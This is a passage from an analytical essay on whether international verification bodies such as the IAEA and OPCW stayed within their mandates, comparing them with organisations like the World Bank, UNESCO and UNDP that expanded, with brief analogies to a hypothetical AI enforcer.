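The IAEA is a harder test, because in the 1990s its members asked it to detect undeclared laboratories. Accountancy could not do this, since an audit covers only the plutonium a state has declared.

Weichselbraun spent 18 months in and around the agency's headquarters while it was adapting to this. She watched training courses and a mock inspection, and interviewed inspectors, analysts, managers and translators. In *Constituting the International Nuclear Order* (2016), she argues that the agency's authority rested on what she calls bureaucratic objectivity, the belief that if officials follow strict procedures, their personal opinions will not affect the result. Trainers even teach inspectors exactly how to tie the knot on a seal, and there is an error code for tying it badly.

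The newer work is harder to reduce to procedure. In a summary of her research for CaMP Anthropology, Weichselbraun describes analysts valued for knowing languages, technologies and particular subjects. They collect information about a country's industry and science and try to work out how it might acquire a weapon. She reports that member states have regarded them with deep suspicion. Her later article, *From Accountants to Detectives* (2020), presents this as a conflict between effectiveness and credibility. The agency needs detective methods to find hidden programmes, but its reports had been persuasive because they looked like accounting.

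Under the state-level concept, inspectors analyze the plausible routes a country could take to a bomb. In *Anna Weichselbraun on Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Ballesteros, 2020), Weichselbraun says the agency first considered covering every possible route, but there were far too many. In countries with large nuclear industries, even the plausible routes proved too numerous. Inspectors complained about the work, and some thought a computer should do it. The agency then added the time each route would take to its guide, so that inspectors could start with the fastest.

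Expertise could mislead here. Engineers are good at guessing what other engineers would do, but Weichselbraun notes that some secret programmes used technologies the IAEA had dismissed as inefficient or out of date. Iraq's electromagnetic separation plants were probably the best example, since the United States had abandoned the method in the 1940s. She also found that inspectors were more at ease with uncertainty than diplomats. Inspectors know they cannot prove that a country has no hidden material. If the IAEA reaches an overconfident conclusion, the pressure for it may well have come from governments.

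Weichselbraun's research undermines the idea that the staff's original profession fixed the limits of the job. When the job changed, the agency asked inspectors to reason differently and brought in people with other skills. Her research does not establish that the newer conclusions are biased. She worked as an intern in the section that trains inspectors, so she had a better view of how people learn and defend their methods than of how analysts reached a conclusion about a particular country.

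### Tips from governments

Analysts draw on scientific papers, trade statistics, news reports and commercial satellite images. They also use what the IAEA calls third-party information, which a government or anyone else volunteers about another country. This might be a record of an export that a government blocked, or intelligence from spies. A government could use such information to direct inspectors at an enemy.

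Technical skill offers some protection when inspectors can test the tips they receive. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared them with genuine correspondence and concluded that they were forgeries, and Mohamed ElBaradei reported this to the Security Council. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took swipe samples there the following year and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Laboratories can determine enrichment from a particle smaller than a speck of dust, though the analysis may take weeks, according to Georgia Tech's account of inspections.

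One tip was false and the other led to something real, but in both cases the inspectors had an object to examine. Much of the evidence about Iran's alleged weapons research was in documents, and the governments that supplied them did not always let the agency show them to Iran. Inspectors could judge whether the documents were consistent with each other, but Iran could not properly respond to those it had not seen.

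Expertise constrains inspectors' findings more than their choice of where to look. Countries with satellites and spies have more influence over that choice, however carefully the laboratory handles the samples.

### Seven years

The OPCW and the IAEA both normally limit professional staff to seven years. The OPCW has generally been stricter about the limit, although its members have allowed it to keep some experienced inspectors longer. The IAEA's exceptions include Laura Rockwood, who worked in its legal office for 28 years.

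A limit on tenure gives officials less reason to expand what they control, since they will not be there to run it. It also brings in people with up-to-date knowledge and gives more countries a turn at the jobs. But the IAEA usually needs four to ten years to conclude for the first time that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, so an inspector who starts on a country may leave before the agency finishes. The OPCW needs people in Syria who have experience of handling chemical munitions, and there are fewer of them now that countries have destroyed their declared stockpiles.

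Short tenure may also make staff less independent. An official who expects to return to a ministry or a national laboratory has a reason not to offend it. The rule probably discourages overreach, but partly by weakening the secretariat in general. That would also discourage an inspector from reporting findings a powerful government would dislike.

### Which comes first, the skill or the task?

At the IAEA and the OPCW, members usually changed the task first, and the staff developed the skills afterward. The IAEA built up its analysis after governments told it to look for undeclared material. The OPCW set up a team of investigators after the 2018 vote, and the team hired outside specialists and laboratories for work it could not do itself. A lack of expertise delayed these changes by months or years. The delay might be shorter with an AI enforcer if its operators could retrain a narrow system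 faster than an agency can recruit specialists in a new field.

Even a delay has some value, because new posts cost money and members can see them in the draft budget. The harder cases are those where existing staff could already do the forbidden work. The Fact-Finding Mission at Douma, for instance, had the skills to consider who was responsible, but did not do so because its mandate excluded the question.

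## Does the lack of coercive power keep a verification body in bounds?

Inspectors with the skills to exceed their mandate may still do little harm if they cannot make anyone obey them. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can send troops or freeze a bank account, and their staff cannot enter a building unless a government lets them in. This weakness might stop a verification body from abusing its position, but it may not stop others from abusing its findings, because they can still use an inspection report to justify a war.

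### What happens after a finding

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, once the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to fix the problem immediately and "shall report" the matter to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state still does nothing within a reasonable time, the agency can withdraw only its own benefits, such as nuclear assistance and membership rights. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat point out in *IAEA safeguards sanctions* that the specific sanctions are all nuclear.

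Losing nuclear assistance matters least to the countries closest to a bomb, because a government that builds its own centrifuges does not need much help from the IAEA. The clause also covers assistance "by a member", so as worded it might let the Board tell Russia to stop supplying Iran's power reactor at Bushehr. But the drafters were writing about projects that the agency itself had arranged, and Russia would be unlikely to comply.

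Accusing a state is much easier than acting against it. A finding of non-compliance needs only a simple majority of the Board members voting, and no member has a veto. A state can't avoid being reported by keeping inspectors out, because the model safeguards agreement also lets the Board report that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone missing. But economic sanctions that bind every country, or the use of force, depend on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

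### North Korea refuses

The IAEA's strongest inspection power is the special inspection. If a state resists one, the Board can declare access essential and urgent, and the state is then legally bound to grant it.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Plutonium produces americium as it ages, so chemists could estimate when North Korea had separated it. The results suggested that it had done so several times over about three years. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like stores for the waste from this process. In February 1993 Director General Hans Blix asked for a special inspection of both.

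North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. The Board looked at the photographs and backed Blix. In March North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, but left the IAEA a year later. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring. The agreement put off the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The IAEA never carried out the special inspection it had sought, and the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and, in 2006, tested a nuclear bomb.

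The inspectors had good evidence, a clear legal right and the Board's support. Their demand helped bring about a deal that froze the programme for eight years, but American diplomats negotiated it, backed by the threat of sanctions and possibly war. The IAEA has been reluctant to make such a demand again. It considered a special inspection in Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor in 2007, but did not demand one. One likely reason is that a refusal would again have shown how little the agency could do about it.

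### The inspection nobody has requested

The OPCW's challenge inspection is stronger on paper. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can ask for an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The Director-General only has to give 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the border.

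The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) must vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The treaty lets the inspected state shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and an accuser that abuses the procedure may have to pay some of the cost.

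No member has ever requested such an inspection, although the United States has publicly accused several others of breaking the Convention. Governments have good reasons to hesitate. Their evidence often comes from spies, and a request might reveal how they got it. A cheat can empty a small laboratory before the inspectors arrive, and a clean report would then embarrass the accuser and help the cheat. The accused might also retaliate with a request of its own. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is no good way to measure this.

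*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection after the Douma attack in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. That would have been the lawful route. But OPCW inspectors were already on their way to Douma when the bombing began, and it seems unlikely that the right to request another team would have changed the coalition's mind.

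### Iran, 2006 to 2026

Iran's first referral shows how much a weak inspectorate can achieve when the Security Council is united. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Russia and China voted for the sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended them, and they returned in September 2025.

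By then the inspectors' position had become much worse.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance but puts off reporting it to the Security Council |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel begins bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA stops inspecting |
| 22 June 2025 | The United States bombs Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin a second campaign |
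| 9 September 2026 | The Board refers Iran to the Security Council |
| 29 November 2026 | Iran still refuses access to the bombed sites |

The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain despite years of questions. The finding was separate from the older inquiry into possible weapons work, and the Board did not find that Iran was building a nuclear weapon. A few days after the bombing began, Director General Rafael Grossi said in a television interview that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

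The Board had delayed the referral to give Iran time to cooperate. It then let four more meetings pass without reporting Iran, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany. The statement calls reporting mandatory, but the Board's members had evidently treated it as something they could postpone for 15 months when they thought delay might be useful.

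The Board finally voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Security Council is unlikely to do much, since Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility". He also said some governments saw it as a way to add legal pressure to the naval blockade and the economic squeeze on Iran.

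Access got worse again after the second bombing campaign. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Ulyanov (2026), said in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* that by early 2026 inspectors had been able to return to every Iranian facility that the 2025 strikes had missed. From the renewed war until November, they entered only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. Iran has also built a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan and has not told the agency exactly where it is.

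The agency had no means of forcing Iran to give it access. On 13 November it reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News). At a Board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand access to the attacked sites unless it condemned the attacks (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

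### Could inspectors help the bombers?

Iran has given several reasons for keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025) that the bombed buildings were probably contaminated and that even Iranian technicians could not safely go there while Iran's enemies threatened to strike again. In June 2026 Iran, Russia and China called guarantees against further attacks "indispensable" for continued cooperation, according to *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (Iran Watch, 2026).

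Iran also fears that inspections would give Israel and the United States a list of targets, since inspectors would have to record which equipment had survived and where the enriched uranium was. In mid-2025 Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called Grossi's insistence on visiting the bombed sites "malign in intent". Iran barred Grossi and accused him of spying for Israel, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran escalates standoff with UN nuclear watchdog*. Little public evidence supports the spying charge, but the fear about targets does not depend on it. The agency's reports on Iran are confidential, yet they go to governments that have bombed the country, and news agencies usually quote them on the same day.

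This argument is weak for the enrichment plants, since everybody already knew where Natanz and Fordow were. Western leaders had revealed Fordow in 2009 using their own intelligence. The argument is much stronger for the highly enriched uranium, because outsiders do not know where all of it is now. An accurate inspection report would help anyone who wanted to destroy what remains.

In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western governments reply that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They acknowledge that safety concerns have affected inspections, but cite the agency's own view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents access. They also stress that the agency has been unable to see the stockpile for more than a year.

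The Western states have the better legal case. Russia accepts that the agreement is binding, although it argues that it wasn't written for an emergency like this one. But the Western statement addresses only whether a building is safe to enter, not whether a report might help guide a missile. That danger is real, since American forces were still striking Iranian military targets in November 2026, according to JNS.

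Iran's secrecy has its own dangers, because governments that cannot see the uranium may assume the worst. Iran also has weak grounds to complain about leaks. *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (Shafaq News, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the IAEA told members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return gradually, through technical steps. They might then be able to confirm quantities before the two sides settle the harder question of who may learn the locations, but Iran has not accepted the proposal.

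### An inspectorate with an army behind it

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the obvious comparison because it had the coercive backing that the IAEA lacks. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM could inspect any site without notice, and an American spy plane took photographs for it. Sanctions on Iraq's oil exports were to stay until Iraq had disarmed, and the United States and Britain were willing to bomb Iraq if it obstructed the inspectors.

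UNSCOM supervised the destruction of hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents and tens of thousands of munitions. In 1995, its questions about imported material for growing bacteria helped force Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

Iraq hid documents and equipment throughout the inspections, so UNSCOM needed intelligence to know where to look. Governments supplied both the intelligence and many of the inspectors. From 1996, inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi security units they suspected of moving evidence. Britain and Israel helped, and in 1998 the United States took over the listening operation. The recordings could also show where Saddam Hussein slept, because the units that hid weapons evidence also protected him.

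In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM as cover for its own spying. According to The Washington Post, American agencies had hidden listening devices in equipment for UNSCOM's remote cameras without telling the commission. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, insisted that it had gathered intelligence only for disarmament. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and the accusation now appeared to be at least partly true.

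By then the inspectors had already left, in December 1998, after Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating. American and British bombing began within a day. The targets included the security units that UNSCOM had been studying, and Iraq never let the commission back.

A year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix, who led it after leaving the IAEA, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC should give them none in return. UNMOVIC still had the right to go anywhere, and when it entered Iraq in November 2002, an American invasion force was assembling nearby.

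### Does weakness restrain the inspectors?

UNSCOM's history supports the claim that a weak body is less likely to abuse its position, but less strongly than it seems to, because much of the abuse was by the United States, which exploited the commission's access. Spies wanted that access because it was so good. An inspectorate that searches a hostile country by force also comes to depend on governments that have spies, since it cannot expect the host to tell it where things are.

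However, UNSCOM differed from the IAEA in more than its Security Council backing. It also borrowed its staff and had close ties to intelligence agencies. UNMOVIC kept the Council's backing but changed the rules on staff and intelligence. It carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months without a comparable scandal. That period is too short to prove much, but it suggests that coercive power need not lead to abuse if the inspectors work only for the UN.

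A verification body's weakness does let the inspected state defend itself by refusing access. Iraq could not refuse UNSCOM without risking air strikes and continued sanctions. A state that faces only the IAEA risks less by refusing, so the agency has to consider whether a demand is reasonable before making it. But a government can keep out good inspectors as easily as bad ones. North Korea did so when inspectors were getting close to the truth, and that experience probably contributed to the IAEA's later caution about special inspections. Here weakness discourages the agency from doing its job as well as from overreaching.

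### Does it restrain anyone else?

A verification body's lack of coercive power does not stop others from misusing its findings. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding and cited it in a letter to the Security Council. The letter also made the much larger claim that Israeli intelligence had confirmed that secret weapons work was accelerating. The Board had made no such finding. In its own letter (United Nations, 2025), the United States justified its strikes as self-defence and said it had first exhausted peaceful measures.

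The Board's vote is very unlikely to have caused the attack, since a campaign of that size takes months to prepare. Ulyanov makes the narrower charge that Israel used the resolution to justify the attack, which is plainly true. When the Board met on 23 June, the American representative said that nothing in the IAEA's Statute prevented a country from defending itself. Iran called this a distortion of international law in a reply published by the IAEA. The Statute leaves the use of force to other law, so the agency had no say in whether its finding could be used to argue for bombing.

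A favourable report may not help the inspected state either. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited the centre twice the year before and reported no activity that broke the Convention, but the three governments trusted their own intelligence instead.

Sweeping powers gave the UN inspectors in Iraq no more control over the use of their findings than the IAEA had in 2025. In January 2003 their head, Hans Blix, criticised Iraq's attitude to disarmament in a report to the Security Council, and American officials used his words to argue for war. In the following weeks he reported better cooperation and asked for more time, but the United States invaded in March. The long search that followed found no stockpiles of banned weapons. An AI system that could only report violations would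 have no more control over how people with weapons used its reports.

A secretariat that softened or delayed its findings when war seemed close, to prevent such misuse, would be making the kind of political judgment that a narrow mandate is supposed to exclude. Governments would then stop taking its silence as a sign that it had found nothing. The Board is better placed to consider timing because its members are governments. In June 2025 they considered it and held back the referral so that diplomacy could continue, but the bombing began the next morning.

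*Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that the strikes and Iran's attacks on the agency could also damage the agency's work in other countries. A government deciding how much to show inspectors now has to consider who else may read their report. Even an honest government has a reason to show inspectors less if it expects its enemies to bomb whatever the inspectors confirm.

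## Why did other international organisations outgrow their mandates?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) took on a good deal of work that its founders had not assigned to it, even though it shares three features with the IAEA and the OPCW: its members vote on its budget, its staff specialise in one field, and it cannot punish governments. If these features explain why the IAEA and the OPCW grew mostly with their members' consent, organisations that grew more freely should lack at least some of them.

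### New work under old treaties

*To Reform the World* (Sinclair, 2017) describes how the ILO, the United Nations and the World Bank expanded their powers without formally amending their founding treaties. Governments created the ILO in 1919 to draft labour standards, which each country could adopt or reject. Between the wars, its officials also began to advise individual governments. This work became known as technical assistance and eventually drew the ILO into economic development.

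The World Bank opened after the Second World War to lend for reconstruction and development. American aid soon paid for much of Europe's rebuilding, so the Bank turned to poorer countries and lent for dams, roads and power stations. By the 1990s it was also helping governments reform their civil services and courts, work it called "governance". Its Articles of Agreement forbid it to interfere in members' politics and require it to weigh only economic considerations. In 1990 its chief lawyer, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that it could still work on governance where this clearly affected economic development. Corrupt officials and slow courts nearly always affect the economy, so his test excluded less than it seemed to. The Articles also let the Bank's own executive directors settle questions about their meaning, so the Bank could take on this work without amending them.

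An amendment might have taken years. Carnegie and Clark (2020) describe an amendment to the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank's sister institution, that changed how it shares out a reserve asset among its members. The IMF's board agreed to the change in 1997, but it also needed the consent of three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the quotas, and it took effect only in 2009. Rules like these give officials a strong reason to reinterpret the old text instead. The IAEA could get formal consent more easily, because the Additional Protocol let willing countries accept new inspections without an amendment to the Statute.

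Naím, in *World Bank*, adds that the Bank's members never agreed on its basic mission and governed it weakly, so its goals multiplied. He also thinks it lacked the competition that forces most organisations to choose between goals. Its finances probably contributed too, because its main lending arm raises most of its money by selling bonds and covers its running costs from its earnings. A member therefore could not have stopped its work by paying late, as the United States did at the OPCW in 2026.

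Member states chose some of this growth. Sinclair's best-known example is armed UN peacekeeping. "There's nothing in the charter about that," he says in Victoria University of Wellington's *Nation building and the making of modern states* (2017), but the General Assembly voted to create the first armed force in 1956. A blurb for his book, quoted by Legal History Blog (2018), claims that the three organisations expanded "often unnoticed by their member states". That is more plausible for advice and loans than for peacekeeping troops.

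### Officials in search of a role

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, moved into bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biology, in the 1990s. It set up an expert committee in 1993, and its member states later adopted declarations on the human genome and on bioethics in general. A research project described in the Graduate Institute's *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics* sets out to test the hypothesis that entrepreneurial officials best explain this kind of growth, because they recruit experts and interested groups to support it. The project also covers the World Health Organization (WHO) and, in less depth, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

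The evidence is better for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which had no environmental mandate when the General Assembly created it in 1965. *Moving beyond Mandates* (Hall 2024) draws on more than fifty interviews to trace how UNDP came to work on climate change. William Draper, a former Wall Street banker who ran UNDP until 1993, saw the environment as a source of future business. A new fund, the Global Environment Facility, opened with $1.2 billion. UNDP was one of only three agencies with access to it, and received more than $150 million from it between 1994 and 1997. Draper's successor, James Gustave Speth, was a committed environmentalist who persuaded the member states on UNDP's board to put sustainability at the centre of its mission in 1996.

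Hall concludes that UNDP's heads led the expansion and then lobbied governments to endorse it. She had no records of their private meetings with governments, so she could not rule out that a government had suggested the idea first. She also rejects the common assumption that officials always want more work. In her account, they consider whether money is available, whether the new issue relates to their existing work, and whether they ought to help. Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General, also lobbied for a larger mandate in 2018, but member states voted for it before the new work began.

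### Pleasing the largest member

Officials may also choose new work to suit a powerful government. Liu's 2026 paper, *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, tests this with 630,500 job advertisements that 234 organisations published between 2007 and 2024. The advertisements show what an organisation wants its staff to do, which may differ from what its treaty says. Liu labelled 3,106 of the advertisements by hand and trained a language model to sort the rest by subject.

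Liu then compared hiring before and after events that made an issue more urgent, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In some organisations, the member with the largest economy had begun to talk more about AI in its UN speeches. After the release, these organisations raised the share of new work devoted to AI and telecommunications by about 24 percentage points, compared with a control group in unrelated fields. The others showed no clear change. Liu also tested the opposite direction, using Donald Trump's election in 2016. Development organisations in which the United States was the largest economy cut the share of new work on climate by about 26 points, relative to organisations with a different largest member.

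Governments do not seem to have caused this growth directly by funding it. For 90 organisations, Liu matched the advertisements to records of earmarked gifts, which donors restrict to a particular purpose. More climate money in one year did not predict more climate hiring in the next. Interviews with 14 staff members suggested that senior officials try to anticipate what their most important member will value. Officials sometimes go further than that member likes. In 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the IMF's main work.

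The AI result is hard to generalise because nearly all the organisations that shifted towards AI were European, and many were agencies of the European Union, which was writing its own AI law at the time. This also makes it hard to separate the effect of what each agency's largest member wanted from that of a Europe-wide effort. Liu also found growth in climate work after 2015, but the control group for that test had only four organisations.

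Job advertisements also do not show whether work is mission creep or authorised. Liu calculates that about 40 percent of the IAEA's staff effort goes to fields outside energy, such as health and agriculture, but the Statute authorises the agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology. The OPCW appears only in the control group for the AI test.

### Sixteen UN bodies

The most systematic comparison that includes the IAEA is about control over officials. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, studied sixteen UN bodies. Agency slack is the collective name for shirking and slippage, the two ways an agent can fail its principal. The researchers read 23 reports by the UN's external inspection unit and scored each body on four conditions:

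- Staffing rules favour the secretariat, for instance because it controls recruitment and can extend contracts.
- Outsiders such as charities, companies and other agencies have wide access.
- The head of the secretariat delegates a lot of authority to its departments.
- The mandate is vague.

They then found two combinations of conditions that consistently went with slack. Both included favourable staffing rules. One added wide outside access and covered seven bodies, including the ILO, WHO and UNESCO. The other added extensive delegation and a vague mandate, and covered UNESCO again, the UN's trade and development body, and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The two combinations together accounted for nine of the eleven cases of slack.

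Counting the cases in their scores separately for each condition shows how much the conditions differ. The seventeen cases include the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganisation.

| Condition | Cases with slack where the condition holds | Cases with slack where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing rules favour the secretariat | 10 of 11 | 1 of 6 |
| Wide access for outsiders | 8 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
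| Extensive delegation to departments | 6 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Vague mandate | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 |

A precise mandate by itself did almost nothing to prevent slack, meaning actions that member governments did not want. The Universal Postal Union and the International Telecommunication Union both have precise mandates and highly technical subjects, yet both showed slack. The International Civil Aviation Organization is just as technical and showed none. Governments tightly controlled appointments there, whereas the secretariats had more control at the postal and telecommunication unions.

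The case of the World Tourism Organization supports the same conclusion. After its reorganisation, its mandate was still vague and outsiders still had access, but its staffing rules favoured the members and its slack score fell from the maximum to a low level.

The FAO is the exception among bodies whose secretariats control staffing, because it showed little slack. Heldt and colleagues suggest that high turnover was one reason. In one year the FAO issued 6,477 short-term contracts, almost twice the number of its regular staff. The seven-year limit at the IAEA and the OPCW may work in a similar way, though much less drastically. Members' control over staff also creates a risk of misuse. UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors from governments, and one of those governments used UNSCOM for spying.

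Officials rarely admit to defying their members, so the researchers detected slack by looking for signs that members had reacted to it: an outside evaluator, a new monitoring committee, a budget cut or a staff cut. The only sign for the IAEA was a budget cut, which governments may make simply to save money. The method would also miss growth that members liked or never noticed, which could include much of what Liu measured.

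### When the members are the problem

Both studies are about what officials do with their freedom. Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design*, argues that governments do more damage than officials do. Governments create an organisation for a common purpose, but each is then tempted to use it for national ends. Officials usually have an interest in doing the job well, because success brings money and influence. Lall tests this on 53 organisations, using performance ratings by five donor governments and a survey of officials, and argues that organisations with real independence from states perform better.

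Lall argues that that independence comes from alliances with groups outside national governments and from technically complex work, which governments find hard to direct. Formal rules, in his account, cannot guarantee it. This complicates the case for narrow expertise as a restraint. Specialised knowledge may keep a secretariat's findings narrow, as at the OPCW's laboratories, but also make it harder for members to notice if the secretariat strays from its mandate.

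Lall compares the FAO with the World Food Programme, which delivers food aid. They have nearly the same members, similar goals and about 4,000 full-time staff each, but donor governments rated the World Food Programme among the best organisations and the FAO among the worst. Neither showed much slack in Heldt and colleagues' scores. The ratings reflect what those governments value and are little guide to whether an organisation kept to its mandate. Even so, the comparison suggests that an organisation can stay under control and still do its job badly, so restraint should not be taken as a sign of success.

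### Comparing the features

The table sets the IAEA's safeguards work and the OPCW beside four bodies that took on new fields. The entries simplify a good deal.

| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW | World Bank | ILO | UNESCO | UNDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it grew | Agreements, a protocol and Board decisions | A vote in 2018 | New readings of its Articles | Advice added to standard-setting | Into bioethics | Into climate work, with board approval |
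| Members control the budget | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Partly, as donors |
| Narrow expertise | Yes | Yes | No | Fairly | No | No |
| No coercive power | Yes | Yes | No, it can refuse loans | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Precise mandate | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Country's consent | Mostly by treaty, in advance | By treaty, in advance | For each loan | For each standard or project | For each project | For each project |
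| Rival great powers among the members | Yes | Yes | Few before 1980 | Seldom before 1945 | Yes, but the United States was absent 1985–2003 | Yes |
| Outside money | Gifts | Gifts | Bond markets | Gifts | Gifts | Gifts and the environment fund |

The ILO and UNESCO have hardly any coercive power and expanded anyway, so a lack of such power does not distinguish the bodies that stayed within their mandates from those that outgrew them. It may, however, limit the harm that expansion does. A UNESCO declaration on bioethics is not binding, but a poor country that needs a World Bank loan may have to accept the Bank's views on its civil service.

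Control of the budget is a slightly better explanation. The World Bank and UNDP could draw on large sums from outside their members' regular contributions, and both changed a great deal. But the ILO and UNESCO depended on dues and still grew. Narrow expertise fits the cases in this table fairly well, although the postal and telecommunication unions are counterexamples. Precision of mandate is no better an explanation, because the ILO outgrew a precise mandate.

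Every organisation in the table needs some form of consent, but governments have different reasons to give or withhold it. A government that asks for advice or a loan wants the organisation to do more, while one under inspection usually wants it to do less and may have a vote. Few governments had a reason to stop UNESCO's bioethicists, who threatened hardly anyone, but a new power for chemical inspectors could lead to an accusation of a war crime.

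### Few cases, chosen for their outcomes

Six organisations are too few to separate the effects of seven features. More cases would help, but these were also not chosen at random. Sinclair chose organisations because they had expanded, and people who write about technical restraint choose the IAEA and the OPCW because they seem restrained. Small technical bodies that kept to their original work attract few historians. If many of them had generous budgets or broad expertise, the case for the three features would be weaker, but we could not learn this from the famous examples.

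Features also tend to occur together. Heldt and colleagues' four conditions can combine in sixteen ways, but their cases cover only ten. The IAEA is the only case with none of the four. It has a precise mandate, strong member influence over staff, little outside access and a Director General who closely controls the departments. Any of these might explain its low slack score, and so might something the researchers did not measure.

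Governments may have feared inspectors from the beginning and given them small budgets and no means of coercion for that reason. The same fear would make governments watch the inspectors closely afterwards. The small budgets and lack of coercive power would then accompany restraint without causing much of it.

### Did hostile members do most of the work?

On this rival explanation, the IAEA and the OPCW stayed near their mandates because their members distrusted one another. The United States and Russia would each ask how the other might exploit any new power given to either organisation. A secretariat that needed the support of both would keep to work that neither could easily attack. Hawkins and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect narrow mandates here, predicting that states will delegate less to an organisation when they want different things or when its voting rules do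 not match the distribution of power.

The World Bank's history fits the idea that a strong second member restrains a secretariat. The Soviet Union took part in the conference that founded the Bank in 1944 but never joined, and the government in Beijing took China's seat only in 1980. For most of its first four decades, the Bank therefore had no powerful opponent of the United States among its members. Liu also finds that organisations moved further into AI when their largest member had much more economic weight than the next few. This finding supports the idea only weakly, because the organisations were mostly European and their leading members were allies.

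Throughout the IAEA's history, its inspectors have had little coercive power and its members have controlled the budget, but the great powers have agreed more at some times than at others. Safeguards expanded around 1970, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and again in the 1990s, when they were on good terms. By 2012 relations were worse, and Russian criticism helped to extract the promises that now limit the state-level concept. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme might by itself explain the growth of the 1990s, but it does not explain why Russia turned against reforms that it had earlier supported.

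The OPCW is a serious problem for this explanation. In 2018, when relations between Russia and the West were very poor, its mandate grew more than it had in two decades. Rivalry helped to cause the expansion. Russia's vetoes in the Security Council had ended the joint investigation in Syria, so Western governments took the task to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. UN peacekeeping began in a similar way. After Britain and France blocked the Security Council during the Suez crisis of 1956, the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, created the first armed peacekeeping force. The Soviet Union and France later refused to pay for some peacekeeping, much as Russia refused to pay for the OPCW's new team.

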